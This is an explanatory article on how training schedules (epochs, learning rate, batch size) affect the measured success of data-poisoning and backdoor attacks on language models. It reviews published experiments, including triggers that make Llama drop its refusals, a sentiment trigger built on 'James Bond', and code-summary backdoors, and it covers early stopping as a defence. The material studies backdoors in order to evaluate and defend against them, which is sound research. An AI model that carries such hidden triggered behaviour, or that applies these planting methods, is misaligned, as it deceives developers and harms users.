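# Epochs, learning rate and overtraining in language model poisoning experiments

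## What a poisoning experiment measures and which training settings it fixes

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker writes or alters some of the training examples to try to teach the model a behaviour its developer doesn't want. In its glossary of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes this from model poisoning, where the attacker interferes with the training process or the model itself. Language models are an obvious target because their developers train on far more data from the public web, users and contractors than anyone could read.

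To study poisoning, researchers plant a known number of malicious examples in a training set, train a model on the mixture and check what it learned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers, or weights) from scratch. They found that 250 malicious documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish after a chosen phrase, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

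The result of a poisoning experiment depends partly on the malicious examples and partly on how the researchers trained the model. They choose the number of epochs, which is how many times the model goes over its data, and the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. Both settings affect how easily a few unusual examples can influence the model, and a real attacker usually can't choose either. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker supplies the data and the victim trains with their own procedure, though many papers assume that the attacker knows that procedure. In an experiment, the researchers act as both attacker and victim.

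### Planting the examples

In an early experiment, reported in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues tried to make a language model treat any text that mentions James Bond as positive. They started from T5, an openly available model, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Their clean data was roughly 500 examples from each of ten datasets, half for classifying texts as positive or negative in tone and half for classifying comments as toxic or not. They inserted between 20 and 400 texts mentioning James Bond, each with a positive label, into five of the ten datasets, and trained the model on everything together.

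The test used thirteen classification tasks that the model had not seen in training. It measured how often the model labeled a text positive when the correct label was negative and "James Bond" had been inserted. A model trained without the malicious examples labeled the same texts for comparison. Any classifier makes some mistakes, so only the poisoned model's additional errors count as the effect of the poisoning.

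A *poison example* is a training example that an attacker has written or altered to teach the model an unwanted behaviour. The *trigger* is the word, phrase or pattern in the input meant to set off that behaviour, here the name James Bond. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. In the 65 papers that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, some attackers used a meaningless string such as "cf" as the trigger, while others used a sentence structure or a style of writing, which a human reader is much less likely to notice.

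Poison examples also differ in whether their labels are correct. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker may attach a wrong answer, such as the label "positive" on a hostile remark about James Bond. In a clean-label attack, every poison example has an answer that a human checker would accept, so the attacker can only choose which correct examples to include. Clean-label attacks are harder to spot and usually weaker. With 100 poison examples, Wan and colleagues got the model to mislabel 92.8% of the test texts using dirty labels and 55.6% using clean labels.

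In another part of their study, Souly and colleagues used a design closer to a current chatbot. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that already follows instructions, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase of three Latin-sounding words came after the request. The training set mixed ordinary instructions, harmful questions followed by refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger followed by harmful answers, with the last two groups equal in size. Without the refusals, the model could fit its training data by complying with every harmful request, and the harmful behavior would not be hidden.

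### Testing with and without the trigger

The headline number in most papers is the *attack success rate* (ASR):

ASR = triggered test inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour ÷ all triggered test inputs

The criterion for showing the behaviour depends on the attack. In the James Bond experiment, the behaviour was a wrong label. In the Llama experiment, it was an answer that complied with a harmful request, and Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify each answer as compliance or refusal. Fendley and colleagues' general definition allows for partial success. Each output gets a score between 0 and 1, for instance for how insulting it is, and the ASR is the average score. A few experiments use a different measure. For the gibberish attack, Souly and colleagues measured how much the perplexity of the model's text (roughly, how improbable the text is) rose after the trigger,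 and counted a rise above 50 as a success.

A high ASR means little by itself. A model that answers "positive" to everything would score 100% on the James Bond test, but its developer would soon discard it. Researchers therefore also report *clean accuracy*, which is how often the model behaves correctly on inputs without the trigger. What counts as correct depends on the attack. In the Llama experiment it means refusing harmful questions that come without the trigger, so clean accuracy there does not measure whether the model can still do arithmetic. Souly and colleagues ran standard benchmarks separately to check that general abilities had survived.

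*Near-trigger accuracy* is how often the model behaves correctly on inputs containing a phrase similar to the trigger but different from it. If the trigger is three Latin-sounding words and the model also misbehaves after three other Latin-sounding words, it has learned a broader trigger than the attacker intended, one that users are more likely to set off by accident. This can happen without lowering clean accuracy. When Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on several batches consisting entirely of poison, near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat but clean accuracy did not change. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs all three scores to be high.

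The size of the attack can be given as a *poison count*, the number of distinct poison examples, or as a *poison rate*, that number as a share of the training set. With 100 poison examples, the rate is about 9% if there are 1,000 clean examples and about 0.1% if there are 100,000. Souly and colleagues varied the clean data over that range in their Llama experiment and found that the count largely determined the ASR, while the amount of clean data made little difference.

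### Gradient steps, batches and epochs

Training a language model means adjusting its weights so that it gives more probability to the text in its training examples. For each example, the software computes a *loss*, a number that is large when the model gives the text low probability. It then computes the *gradient*, which measures how the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly on its own. A *gradient step* moves every weight a small distance against its gradient, which makes the loss smaller.

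The software does not usually take a step after every example. It averages the gradient over a group of examples, the *batch*, and the number of examples in the group is the *batch size*. In its simplest form the rule for a step is

w_new = w_old − η × g

where w is a weight, g is the average gradient for that weight over the batch, and η (eta) is the *learning rate*. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes the learning rate as a multiplier on how much each weight goes up or down. Doubling it doubles the step. Most language-model training uses a more elaborate rule that rescales the gradient for each weight separately, but the learning rate multiplies the step there too.

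Many developers also lower the learning rate as training proceeds, which is called *learning-rate decay*. An example seen late in the run then changes the weights less than it would have earlier. If the rate falls linearly to zero, its average over the run is half its starting value. Souly and colleagues kept the rate constant at 0.00005 in their Llama experiment.

An *epoch* is one full pass over the training set. A model trained for three epochs is trained on every example three times, usually in a different order each time. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, a guide for customers who train its models on their own data, recommends adding one or two epochs if the model does not follow the training data closely enough, and removing one or two if its answers become less varied than expected. OpenAI's API reference allows any number of epochs from 1 to 50 for one of its training methods.

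Epochs, batch size, learning rate and decay together make up the *training schedule*. The update rule gives a rough idea of how they combine for poison. In a batch of 32, a single poison example supplies one thirty-second of the average gradient. If that example's own gradient stayed the same throughout training, the total push from all the poison would be proportional to

learning rate × number of times the model trains on a poison example ÷ batch size

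The formula is only a first approximation, because the gradient shrinks as the model learns to predict the example. The tenth pass should therefore change the model less than the first. Still, the formula shows that training for more epochs and raising the learning rate affect the poison in similar ways, and a paper's poison rate does not appear in it.

The Llama and T5 experiments both concern *post-training*, which is all the training a language model receives after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which each output is scored and the model is trained to produce outputs that score well.

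### One poison rate and three different exposures

Suppose a training set has 5,000 examples, 100 of them poison, and the batch size is 32. The poison rate is 100 ÷ 5,000, or 2%. One epoch takes 5,000 ÷ 32 gradient steps, or about 156 (157 if the software also takes a step on the eight leftover examples). The number of *poison exposures*, which is how many times the model trains on a poison example, is the poison count multiplied by the number of epochs.

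| Epochs | Poison count | Poison rate | Gradient steps | Poison exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2% | about 156 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 2% | about 469 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 2% | about 1,563 | 1,000 |

The poison count is the same in all three rows, and so is the rate, because the clean examples repeat along with the poison. But the model in the last row has trained on poison ten times as often as the model in the first. It has also taken more steps on batches containing poison. With the examples in random order, a little under half of the batches contain at least one poison example, which comes to about 75 steps in one epoch and about 750 in ten. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of these steps matters in its own right. When they put more poison into each batch during pretraining, the model needed more poison examples in total before the attack worked, possibly because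 it needs a certain number of successive steps on poison.

The first and last rows are close to real practice. Wan and colleagues trained on about 5,000 examples for ten epochs, so their runs with 100 poison examples involved about 1,000 exposures. Souly and colleagues trained Llama for a single epoch with a batch size of 32, so 100 poison examples meant 100 exposures. The ten-epoch runs used a lower learning rate, 0.00001 against 0.00005 for the single epoch. Multiplying exposures by learning rate reduces the tenfold gap to a twofold one, before allowing for the different models, tasks and batch sizes. Comparing the two papers by poison rate, or even by poison count, would miss these differences.

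Reporting habits make the comparison harder than necessary. Fendley and colleagues define the poison rate as the number of poison training examples divided by the size of the training set, which ignores the number of epochs. Souly and colleagues criticize earlier work on post-training attacks for often giving the rate without the absolute number of poison examples. They report that number, but it is enough only for a single epoch, where it equals the number of exposures, so their result cannot show whether an attacker needs 100 different poison examples or whether ten examples seen ten times would work as well.

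If two papers use the same poison rate but report different attack success rates (ASRs), a difference in training schedule may explain the gap. Large post-training runs are usually said to use one to three epochs, whereas Wan and colleagues used ten. It is therefore unclear which published attack successes and defence failures would have changed with fewer epochs or a lower learning rate.

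## When a training schedule is a confound and when it is part of the attack

Whether training for ten epochs is a flaw in a poisoning experiment or a fair assumption depends on what the experiment compares and on who would train the model in a real attack.

A *confound* is a factor that varies along with the one under study and could itself produce the result credited to it. Suppose attack A reaches an ASR of 80% after ten epochs and attack B reaches 40% after three. The 40-point gap has two parts:

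gap = (A at ten epochs − B at ten epochs) + (B at ten epochs − B at three epochs)

Suppose researchers train a model poisoned with attack A for ten epochs and one poisoned with attack B for three, then compare their attack success rates (ASR). Part of the gap is the difference between the attacks at ten epochs, and the rest is the change in B's ASR that seven more epochs would have produced. The researchers have measured only the total, so they can't say how much of it is due to attack A. If they had trained both models for ten epochs, the schedule would not confound the comparison, however strongly it affects ASR.

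A *moderator* is a factor that changes the size of an effect. If 100 poison examples raise the ASR by 90 points after ten epochs and by 30 points after one, the number of epochs moderates the effect of the poison. The ten-epoch result is correct for ten epochs and misleads only if someone applies it to a one-epoch run.

The schedule can also be a condition of the *threat model*, which is a paper's statement of what the attacker can see and change. The schedule is part of the attack only when the attacker sets it, and an attacker would be expected to choose a favourable one.

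### Who sets the schedule

Most often, a developer trains on outside data, and the attacker controls some of that data but nothing else. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) used this threat model in *PoisonForge*, where the attacker can't alter the training algorithm or even the order of the examples. They mixed 10 poison examples into 1,000 ordinary ones and trained 12 open models to insert a chosen name, place, animal or year into their output when asked for a certain kind of text, such as a poem. (The task itself takes the place of a trigger.) They trained for six epochs so that the poisoning signal could "fully manifest", but that is an attacker's reason, and this attacker doesn't choose the number of epochs. Six epochs may be normal for someone adapting a small model to 1,000 examples, but then the paper should justify the choice by what such developers usually do. Training for six epochs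 also shows the model each poison example six times, for 60 poison exposures in total.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads the data and chooses some settings, such as the number of epochs, and the provider decides the rest. Souly and colleagues repeated their attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface and again found that the number of poison examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. If the customer is the victim, such as a firm that bought its training data from a careless supplier, the realistic schedule is whatever the firm would have picked anyway. But the customer might also be the attacker, uploading poison to get a model that stops refusing harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. Every setting the customer controls is then part of the attack, up to the maximum the service allows.

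An attacker who publishes poisoned weights (model poisoning, rather than data poisoning) controls every training setting. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who trains a backdoored model that a practitioner then downloads. They point out that such an attacker only has to train the model once, and in one of their settings they trained for 200 epochs. Ten epochs is therefore realistic for this attacker, even if a careful developer would have stopped sooner, though the attacker still has to keep clean accuracy up. If the person who downloads the model fine-tunes it on their own data, they choose that second schedule, so a paper on whether the backdoor survives has to justify it separately.

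The ten epochs that Wan and colleagues used need justification if the study is about a developer training on contaminated data, but not if it is about a poisoned model uploaded for others to download, because in that case the attacker chooses the training schedule.

### Claims that a schedule can confound

Any claim that a certain number of poison examples is enough depends on the training schedule. Sun and colleagues' main claim is that 10 are enough, since 11 of their 12 models exceeded an ASR of 70%. That result uses the best of 16 attack configurations for each model, and the average ASR over all configurations was 38.8%. Comparing their 10 with a number from a one-epoch experiment would confuse the strength of the attack with the effect of repeating the examples six times.

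The confound can also arise within one experiment. Suppose researchers add more and more clean data but hold the number of gradient steps at 1,000, with a batch size of 32. The model makes 32 passes over a set of 1,000 examples but about a third of a pass over a set of 100,000, so it trains on each poison example about a hundred times less often. The ASR would probably fall as the clean data grew, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because clean data dilutes the poison or because the model trained less on each poison example.

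A comparison in *PoisonForge* has a similar problem with the learning rate. Sun and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 43.1% of the time on average with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen, and 4.7% of the time when they trained all the weights. They suggest that full training dilutes the poison signal. However, they used a learning rate of 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.00001 for full training, and this tenfold difference could produce some or all of the gap. In the ablations in *SCOUT* (2025), a paper on a poisoning defence, full fine-tuning gave higher ASRs than LoRA. The two papers use different tasks, so this result weakens Sun and colleagues' explanation but doesn't refute it. Giving both methods the same learning rate wouldn't fully settle the question, because the best rate for a few added weights may differ from the best rate for the whole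 model. A fairer comparison would tune each method on clean data and then add the poison.

Evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable is mixed. Sun and colleagues found almost no relation between model size and ASR across 864 configurations (a partial correlation of 0.05, not statistically significant). Bowen and colleagues, whose work Souly and colleagues discuss, concluded that larger models are more susceptible. Both findings could be right if larger models learn unusual examples in fewer passes, because the gap between larger and smaller models could then be wide after one epoch and closed after six. This is a guess, but reporting ASR after each epoch would test it. Papers on language models and security often generalize across models without enough evidence. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) judged that 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed did so. None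 of the nine pitfalls they list concerns the training schedule.

When evaluating a defence, it matters whether the attacker or the developer controls the training schedule. Yan and colleagues showed that some backdoor detectors do worse when the attacker trains unusually hard or unusually gently. Those failures count against the detectors because the attacker chooses the schedule. But if a data filter fails in an experiment where the developer trains for ten epochs, the failure might disappear with two.

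The clearest case of attack rankings that depend on training conditions comes from older work on image classifiers. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt four published attacks as faithfully as they could, then retrained the victim models under more typical conditions. They normalized the images, added random flips and crops, and used stochastic gradient descent, by then the dominant method for such networks.

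| Attack | ASR in the original setup | ASR under common training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% |

Their main text gives 19% for the convex polytope attack, but their appendix gives 12%. Even the order of the attacks changed, with convex polytope going from a close second to a distant second and the clean-label backdoor falling from third to last. The network also mattered, and feature collision succeeded 4% of the time on ResNet-18, which is more widely used than the network in the original work.

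Some of the original setups were also odd as threat models. The feature-collision experiments fine-tuned a network on the same images it had already learned from, now with poison added, which assumes an attacker who can alter the data only for the last few epochs. Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the optimiser, the network and the size of the dataset rather than the number of epochs, so their results don't measure the effect of epochs, but they do show how much of a published ASR can come from how the researchers trained the victim model.

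### Attack success rates near 0% and 100%

Training both models on the same schedule removes the confound, but a badly chosen schedule can still hide a difference between attacks, because attacks that reach 100% ASR look equal. Suppose an improvement to an attack adds 1 to the log-odds of success, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the ASR. It would raise an ASR of 50% to 73%, but an ASR of 1% only to 2.7%. It would raise an ASR of 99% to 99.6%, a change that is hard to distinguish from noise.

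In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch on a standard image dataset with 500 poison images. One attack succeeded 26% of the time, but the success rates of the other five, between 0.67% and 2.67%, were too close to zero to rank usefully.

Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying how the poison was distributed among the batches. Three of the resulting backdoors had an attack success rate (ASR) of almost 100%, but they weakened at different speeds when training continued on clean text. One that initially weakened faster than another was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about the cause, but the backdoors had already differed before the clean training in a way the ASR didn't measure.

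An ASR near zero can mislead in the same way, by making a backdoor look gone. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the ASR of a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning fell to near zero after later clean training with either a reinforcement learning method or one based on preferences between answers. But when attackers poisoned both stages, the combined attack was stronger than either alone.

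One remedy is to choose poison counts that produce an intermediate ASR. Another is to measure how quickly an attack reaches a fixed ASR. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts the epochs an attack needs to reach an ASR of 90% while clean accuracy stays within 5% of an unpoisoned model's, and records a failure if 50 epochs aren't enough. Two attacks that both finish at 100% can then get different scores. A limit of 50 epochs suits an attacker who does the training, but if a developer does it, the useful part of the scale is the first few epochs.

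### Separating repetition from extra training

Training on the same data for ten epochs instead of one multiplies the poison exposures, the gradient steps and the sum of the learning rates over the run by ten. The larger sum lets the weights move further from where they started. If the ASR rises, any of these three changes could be responsible. Only the repeated exposure is specific to epochs, since a large one-epoch run also takes many steps.

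Three further runs, compared with a one-epoch baseline, can separate them. The table uses a poison count of k = 100, E = 10 epochs, 4,900 clean examples in the small dataset and a batch size of 32.

| Run | Distinct poison examples | Clean examples | Epochs | Gradient steps | Poison exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 4,900 | 1 | about 156 | 100 |
| Repeated | 100 | 4,900 | 10 | about 1,563 | 1,000 |
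| Fresh | 1,000 | 49,000 | 1 | about 1,563 | 1,000 |
| Diluted | 100 | 49,000 | 1 | about 1,534 | 100 |

The repeated and fresh runs have the same poison rate, number of steps and number of exposures, and differ only in whether the examples recur. The diluted run has as many distinct poison examples as the repeated run and nearly as many steps, but the model trains on each example once. The learning rate must follow the same schedule in all three long runs.

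If the repeated and fresh runs reach similar ASRs, well above the diluted run's, then ASR depends on the total number of poison exposures. An attacker would then need to supply about 1,000 poison examples in a one-epoch run to match a published result that used 100 examples and ten epochs.

If the fresh run does better than the repeated one, new examples teach the model more than repeats do. This would be unsurprising, since the gradient from an example shrinks as the model learns it. In the extreme case, the repeated run does no better than the diluted one, which would mean that the extra passes over the poison added nothing and that the published count of 100 also holds for one epoch. If the repeated run does better than the fresh one, repetition itself is helping the attack, perhaps through memorisation. That would be a bigger problem for the published results, because a ten-epoch experiment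 would overstate the danger to a developer who trains for one epoch, even if the attacker had ten times as many examples.

Comparing the diluted run with the baseline isolates the effect of the additional clean training. If the ASR goes up, the longer run alone helps the model learn the poison. If it goes down, clean data weakens the attack, and the number of poison examples an attacker needs will grow with the dataset. The one-epoch Llama experiments by Souly and colleagues come close to this comparison, and extra clean data made little difference in them. Their runs with different poison counts come close to the fresh run, but they have no repeated run.

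The repeated run in this design reuses the clean examples as well as the poison, so it might overfit to both. Researchers could avoid repeating the clean examples by putting ten copies of each poison example into the large clean dataset and training for one epoch. The distinct poison examples also need to differ substantially, because a thousand examples made from one template with a few words swapped are close to being repeats.

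### What a poisoning paper should report

A reader can judge how far a result carries over if the paper gives the following.

- A schedule that the researchers chose on clean validation data alone, meaning ordinary held-out examples, before they looked at any ASR. A developer who doesn't know about the poison has nothing else to go on. In one of their settings, Yan and colleagues stopped training when the ASR reached 70%, which makes sense for their attacker but is something no victim could do.
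- ASR and clean accuracy after every epoch. This costs little, since the researchers need only test the model as it trains, and it lets a developer who trains for two epochs look up the second. If the learning rate decays, though, the model after epoch two of ten differs from one that trained for two epochs in total, because its learning rate has not yet come down.
- The poison count as well as the rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the rate at 1% while they enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000, and with it the poison from 5 images to 500. The ASR of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, and that of the clean-label backdoor rose from 6% to 92%. With more than one epoch, a paper should give the exposures too.
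- Several training runs with different random seeds. The standard error of a success rate p over n independent trials is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), so at 50% it is about 16 points for ten trials and 5 points for a hundred. The original hidden-trigger paper showed results for ten trials on that dataset, and Schwarzschild and colleagues ran a hundred. Testing one trained model on hundreds of prompts is no substitute, because it can't show how much the ASR would change if the researchers trained the model again. Souly and colleagues plot the median of five fine-tuning runs at each point. Sun and colleagues tried three data seeds on three of their 12 models and found standard deviations below 7 points.
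- An unpoisoned control, trained on the same schedule. One of the words that Sun and colleagues' attack tried to plant was "birds", and a model may well put birds in a poem without any help from an attacker.

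## More epochs over the same poison examples

Most poisoning papers report the attack success rate only at the end of training. A few measure it during training, and in most of these the backdoor forms late, after the model has learned most of its ordinary task. This is the main evidence that a short training schedule protects a developer. In some experiments, though, extra epochs barely helped the attack, and in others they weakened it.

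### ASR rises later than clean accuracy

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to classify passages from film reviews as positive or negative. They wanted it to classify any text mentioning "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. In the simplest version of the attack, they took negative sentences containing the film's title, labeled them positive and added them to a training set of 67,439 examples. They tested the model on 100 negative sentences with the film's title inserted. With 50 poison examples, about 0.07% of the training set, the model classified all 100 as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by no more than 0.1 points.

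They trained until validation accuracy (on clean held-out examples) peaked, which they describe as the standard setup. Validation accuracy rose quickly and then stayed almost level, while the attack success rate climbed gradually, so the later epochs strengthened the backdoor but did little for the ordinary task. This wasn't overtraining in the strict sense, because training ended at the peak. A careful developer following the same rule would have ended up with the same backdoor.

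The curve is for one trigger and the simplest poison. The paper's main attack, which uses poison examples that never mention the film's title, reached an ASR of 49% with 50 examples. Its ASR may rise at a different speed over the epochs.

Three years later, Wan and colleagues found the same order of events in their James Bond experiment, which used Tk-Instruct, a version of T5 trained to follow written instructions. With 100 dirty-label poison examples, the 3-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 21.4% after two epochs and 92.8% after ten. The biggest changes came after three to six epochs, both in this model and in the 11-billion-parameter one. Wan and colleagues attribute the delay to poison examples being outliers, which the model takes longer to learn than ordinary data. Stopping early also weakened clean-label poison.

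The epoch curves also show differences between models that finish training with similar ASR. After ten epochs, the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter models were both close to 100%, more than double the ASR of the 770-million-parameter model. Larger models needed fewer iterations to reach a given ASR, so a schedule short enough to protect a small model may be too long for a large one. The effect of model size may depend on the attack. In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues trained models to produce useless output on any task when the trigger appeared. The largest model was the most robust to this attack, losing 25.0 points of performance on average, compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

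Comparing these curves epoch by epoch would be misleading, because the number of examples in an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. RoBERTa processed 67,439 examples in one epoch, more than the roughly 50,000 that Tk-Instruct processed in ten. Tk-Instruct had therefore trained on each poison example ten times after less total training than RoBERTa needed to train on each one once. On a larger dataset, a model trains on more clean examples for each pass over the poison, so it may need fewer passes before its clean accuracy levels off.

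Epoch curves for current models are scarce. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoning attacks on models that reason step by step, varied the number of training epochs and found that ASR and benchmark scores improved with more of them. When clean accuracy levels off first, as in the earlier pattern, a developer can drop the last few epochs with little loss. But if benchmark scores are still rising, a developer who chooses the number of epochs by benchmark score also gets a stronger backdoor.

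Sun and colleagues train for up to six epochs, citing Wan and colleagues, and report the ASR at the sixth. Wan and colleagues saw the biggest changes over a range that ended at six epochs, but they used T5 models and 100 poison examples, while Sun and colleagues used much newer models and 10 poison examples. The ASR at epochs one to five would show whether Sun and colleagues' attack needs all six. Sun and colleagues also found that the ASR dropped substantially when they computed the loss on the prompt as well as the answer, so how much a model learns from each pass over the poison also depends on other settings.

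### Fewer epochs or a lower learning rate

Wan and colleagues also tried training for all ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate. The table compares the three runs of the 3-billion-parameter model, each with 100 poison examples.

| Epochs | Learning rate | Epochs × learning rate | Poison exposures | ASR | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 92.8% | baseline |
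| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 200 | 21.4% | 4.5% lower |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 29.9% | 8.0% lower |

The number of exposures isn't enough to predict the ASR, since the two ten-epoch runs have the same number but their ASRs differ by 63 points. Multiplying epochs by learning rate correctly puts the original run far ahead of the other two, but it gets those two in the wrong order. The run with the low learning rate has half the product of the two-epoch run, yet its ASR is 8.5 points higher. The mismatch gets worse if the learning rate fell linearly to zero over ten epochs and the two-epoch figure comes from partway through the original run. The product is then 0.000018 for the two-epoch run and 0.000005 for the run with the low learning rate.

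The gap of 8.5 points is between two single runs and could easily be noise. Wan and colleagues saw enough variation between training runs that adding poison examples sometimes appeared to lower the ASR, and the trend became mostly smooth only when they averaged three runs. In their experiment with useless output, poisoning 18 tasks lowered performance by 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the run.

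The optimiser could also be responsible. Adam and similar optimisers, which are common for language models, divide each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. With these optimisers, ten epochs at a small learning rate may not have the same effect as one epoch at ten times that rate, even though the product of epochs and learning rate is the same.

Ordinary errors may also account for part of the gap, since these ASRs include texts that an unpoisoned model would get wrong. Validation accuracy does follow the order of the products, and the run with the low learning rate produced the worst classifier, so more of its 29.9% may be ordinary error. Training unpoisoned models on each of the three schedules would show how much of each ASR is ordinary error.

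Two epochs at the normal learning rate gave a lower ASR and a smaller loss of accuracy than ten epochs at a tenth of that rate. Wan and colleagues tested only one reduced rate, though, and a smaller reduction might have worked better.

### When extra epochs add little or weaken the attack

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, trained three code models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, to summarize Java functions. They don't give the models' sizes. Each poison example paired a function containing a trigger with the same summary, which claimed that the function safely loads training data. The trigger was a fixed line of code that never runs, a line built from a template with some random parts, or a comment written by another model. They trained on 10,000 functions for up to ten epochs, with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch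 size of 1.

How the ASR changed over the epochs depended on the number of poison examples. At a poison rate of 0.05% (five examples), the average ASR of CodeT5 and PLBART was below 0.01% in the first three epochs and rose significantly after that. At 0.1% (ten examples), the ASR in most cases levelled off soon after the fourth epoch. At 5% (500 examples), the ASR was already above 99% after the first epoch.

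To check the pattern at the two low rates, they used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired measurements (here, presumably, the same model and trigger at different epochs) by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. The test suits scores that bunch near 0% and 100% because it doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many comparisons. ASR was lower in epochs one to three than in epochs four to ten, with a corrected p-value below 0.05 and a large effect.

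Additional epochs don't always help the attacker. With five poison examples and the fixed trigger, the ASR of CodeT5+ fell steadily from over 90% at epoch four to about 25% at epoch ten. The ASR of CodeT5 with the template trigger declined from epoch seven onwards. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the five examples instead of learning the trigger. With so few examples, a different five might have produced a different curve. But if the fall is real, reporting only the tenth epoch would understate how well the attack works against a developer who stops at the fourth.

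The batch size of 1 helps to explain why five examples were enough. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of exposures and dividing by the batch size gives 0.001 for five poison examples over four epochs. The same calculation gives about 0.00016 for 100 poison examples in the one-epoch Llama runs by Souly and colleagues, which used a batch size of 32. By this rough measure, the five examples change the weights about six times as much as the hundred. Wang and colleagues' own batch-size experiment is consistent with this. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the mean ASR fell from over 80% with a batch size of 1 to under 5% with a batch size of 32.

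Preference training gave a flatter curve. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. They poisoned about 4,800 pairs, 3% of a dataset of 160,800. In each poisoned pair, they added the trigger "What do you think?" to the prompt and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the better answer to mention a target such as Tesla. They measured attack success as the increase in the share of answers that mention the target, compared with a model trained on clean data.

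After one epoch, Yi-1.5-9B was the most resistant of the 22 models Fu and colleagues tested. The trigger raised its mentions of Tesla by 0.41 points and of Trump by 1.77. They then trained it for between one and five epochs to see whether the resistance would last. The attacks generally did better than after one epoch, but the gain stayed below 10 points and did not rise steadily with the number of epochs. Five epochs over 4,800 poison pairs give about 24,000 exposures, 24 times as many as in Wan and colleagues' ten-epoch runs.

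The DPO loss offers a possible reason. For each pair it is

loss = −ln σ(m), with σ(m) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m))

where m measures how far training has raised the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's. The strength of the push on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(m), which is 0.5 at the start, when m is 0, and about 0.05 once m reaches 3. Fu and colleagues' poisoned answers were still better than the answers they competed with. A separate scoring model gave the Tesla answers 59.5 on average and the rejected answers 55.3. A model that has learned ordinary preferences may therefore favour most of the poisoned answers without ever learning to bring up Tesla after the trigger, and further passes would then teach it little.

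Fu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but another of their attacks fits it. In that attack, they used a different dataset and swapped the better and worse answers in 5% of the pairs, so the poison contradicted ordinary preferences. One epoch on this data was enough to lower Yi-1.5-9B's helpfulness score by 49 points, from about 60, when the trigger was present.

The flat curve may not be typical of preference training, since it comes from the model that was most resistant to poisoning. The choice of trigger may also matter more than the number of epochs. When Fu and colleagues changed the trigger from "What do you think?" to "energy saving mode" in a one-epoch attack on Llama-3-8B, the increase in Tesla mentions went from 5.6 points to 93.6.

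### Stopping early as a defence

Wallace and colleagues and Wan and colleagues both proposed stopping training early as a defence. Its appeal is that the developer doesn't need to know anything about the trigger or find any poison. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, stopping after two epochs cut the ASR by 71 points for a 4.5% loss of validation accuracy, although the model still mislabeled about one triggered text in five. (They also used a two-epoch model to search for poison examples to delete, since by six epochs many of those examples no longer stood out.)

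Stopping after two epochs lowers accuracy whether or not anyone has attacked. If one training set in a hundred contains poison, a developer who always stops then loses 4.5% accuracy on a hundred models to weaken one backdoor. That might be sensible for a content filter that attackers have a strong motive to evade, but hard to justify for most other models. The loss would be larger where benchmark scores keep improving with more epochs, as they did in *Thought-Transfer*.

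It is also hard to know how early to stop because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, a developer who is unaware of an attack can't measure its ASR. Their own attack reached 100% ASR under the usual rule of stopping at peak validation accuracy. A stricter rule, stopping as soon as validation accuracy is improving only slightly, might have ended the RoBERTa run before the backdoor was strong. But Tk-Instruct was still 4.5% short of its ten-epoch accuracy after two epochs, so the same rule could have let its training run into the epochs where the ASR rose fastest.

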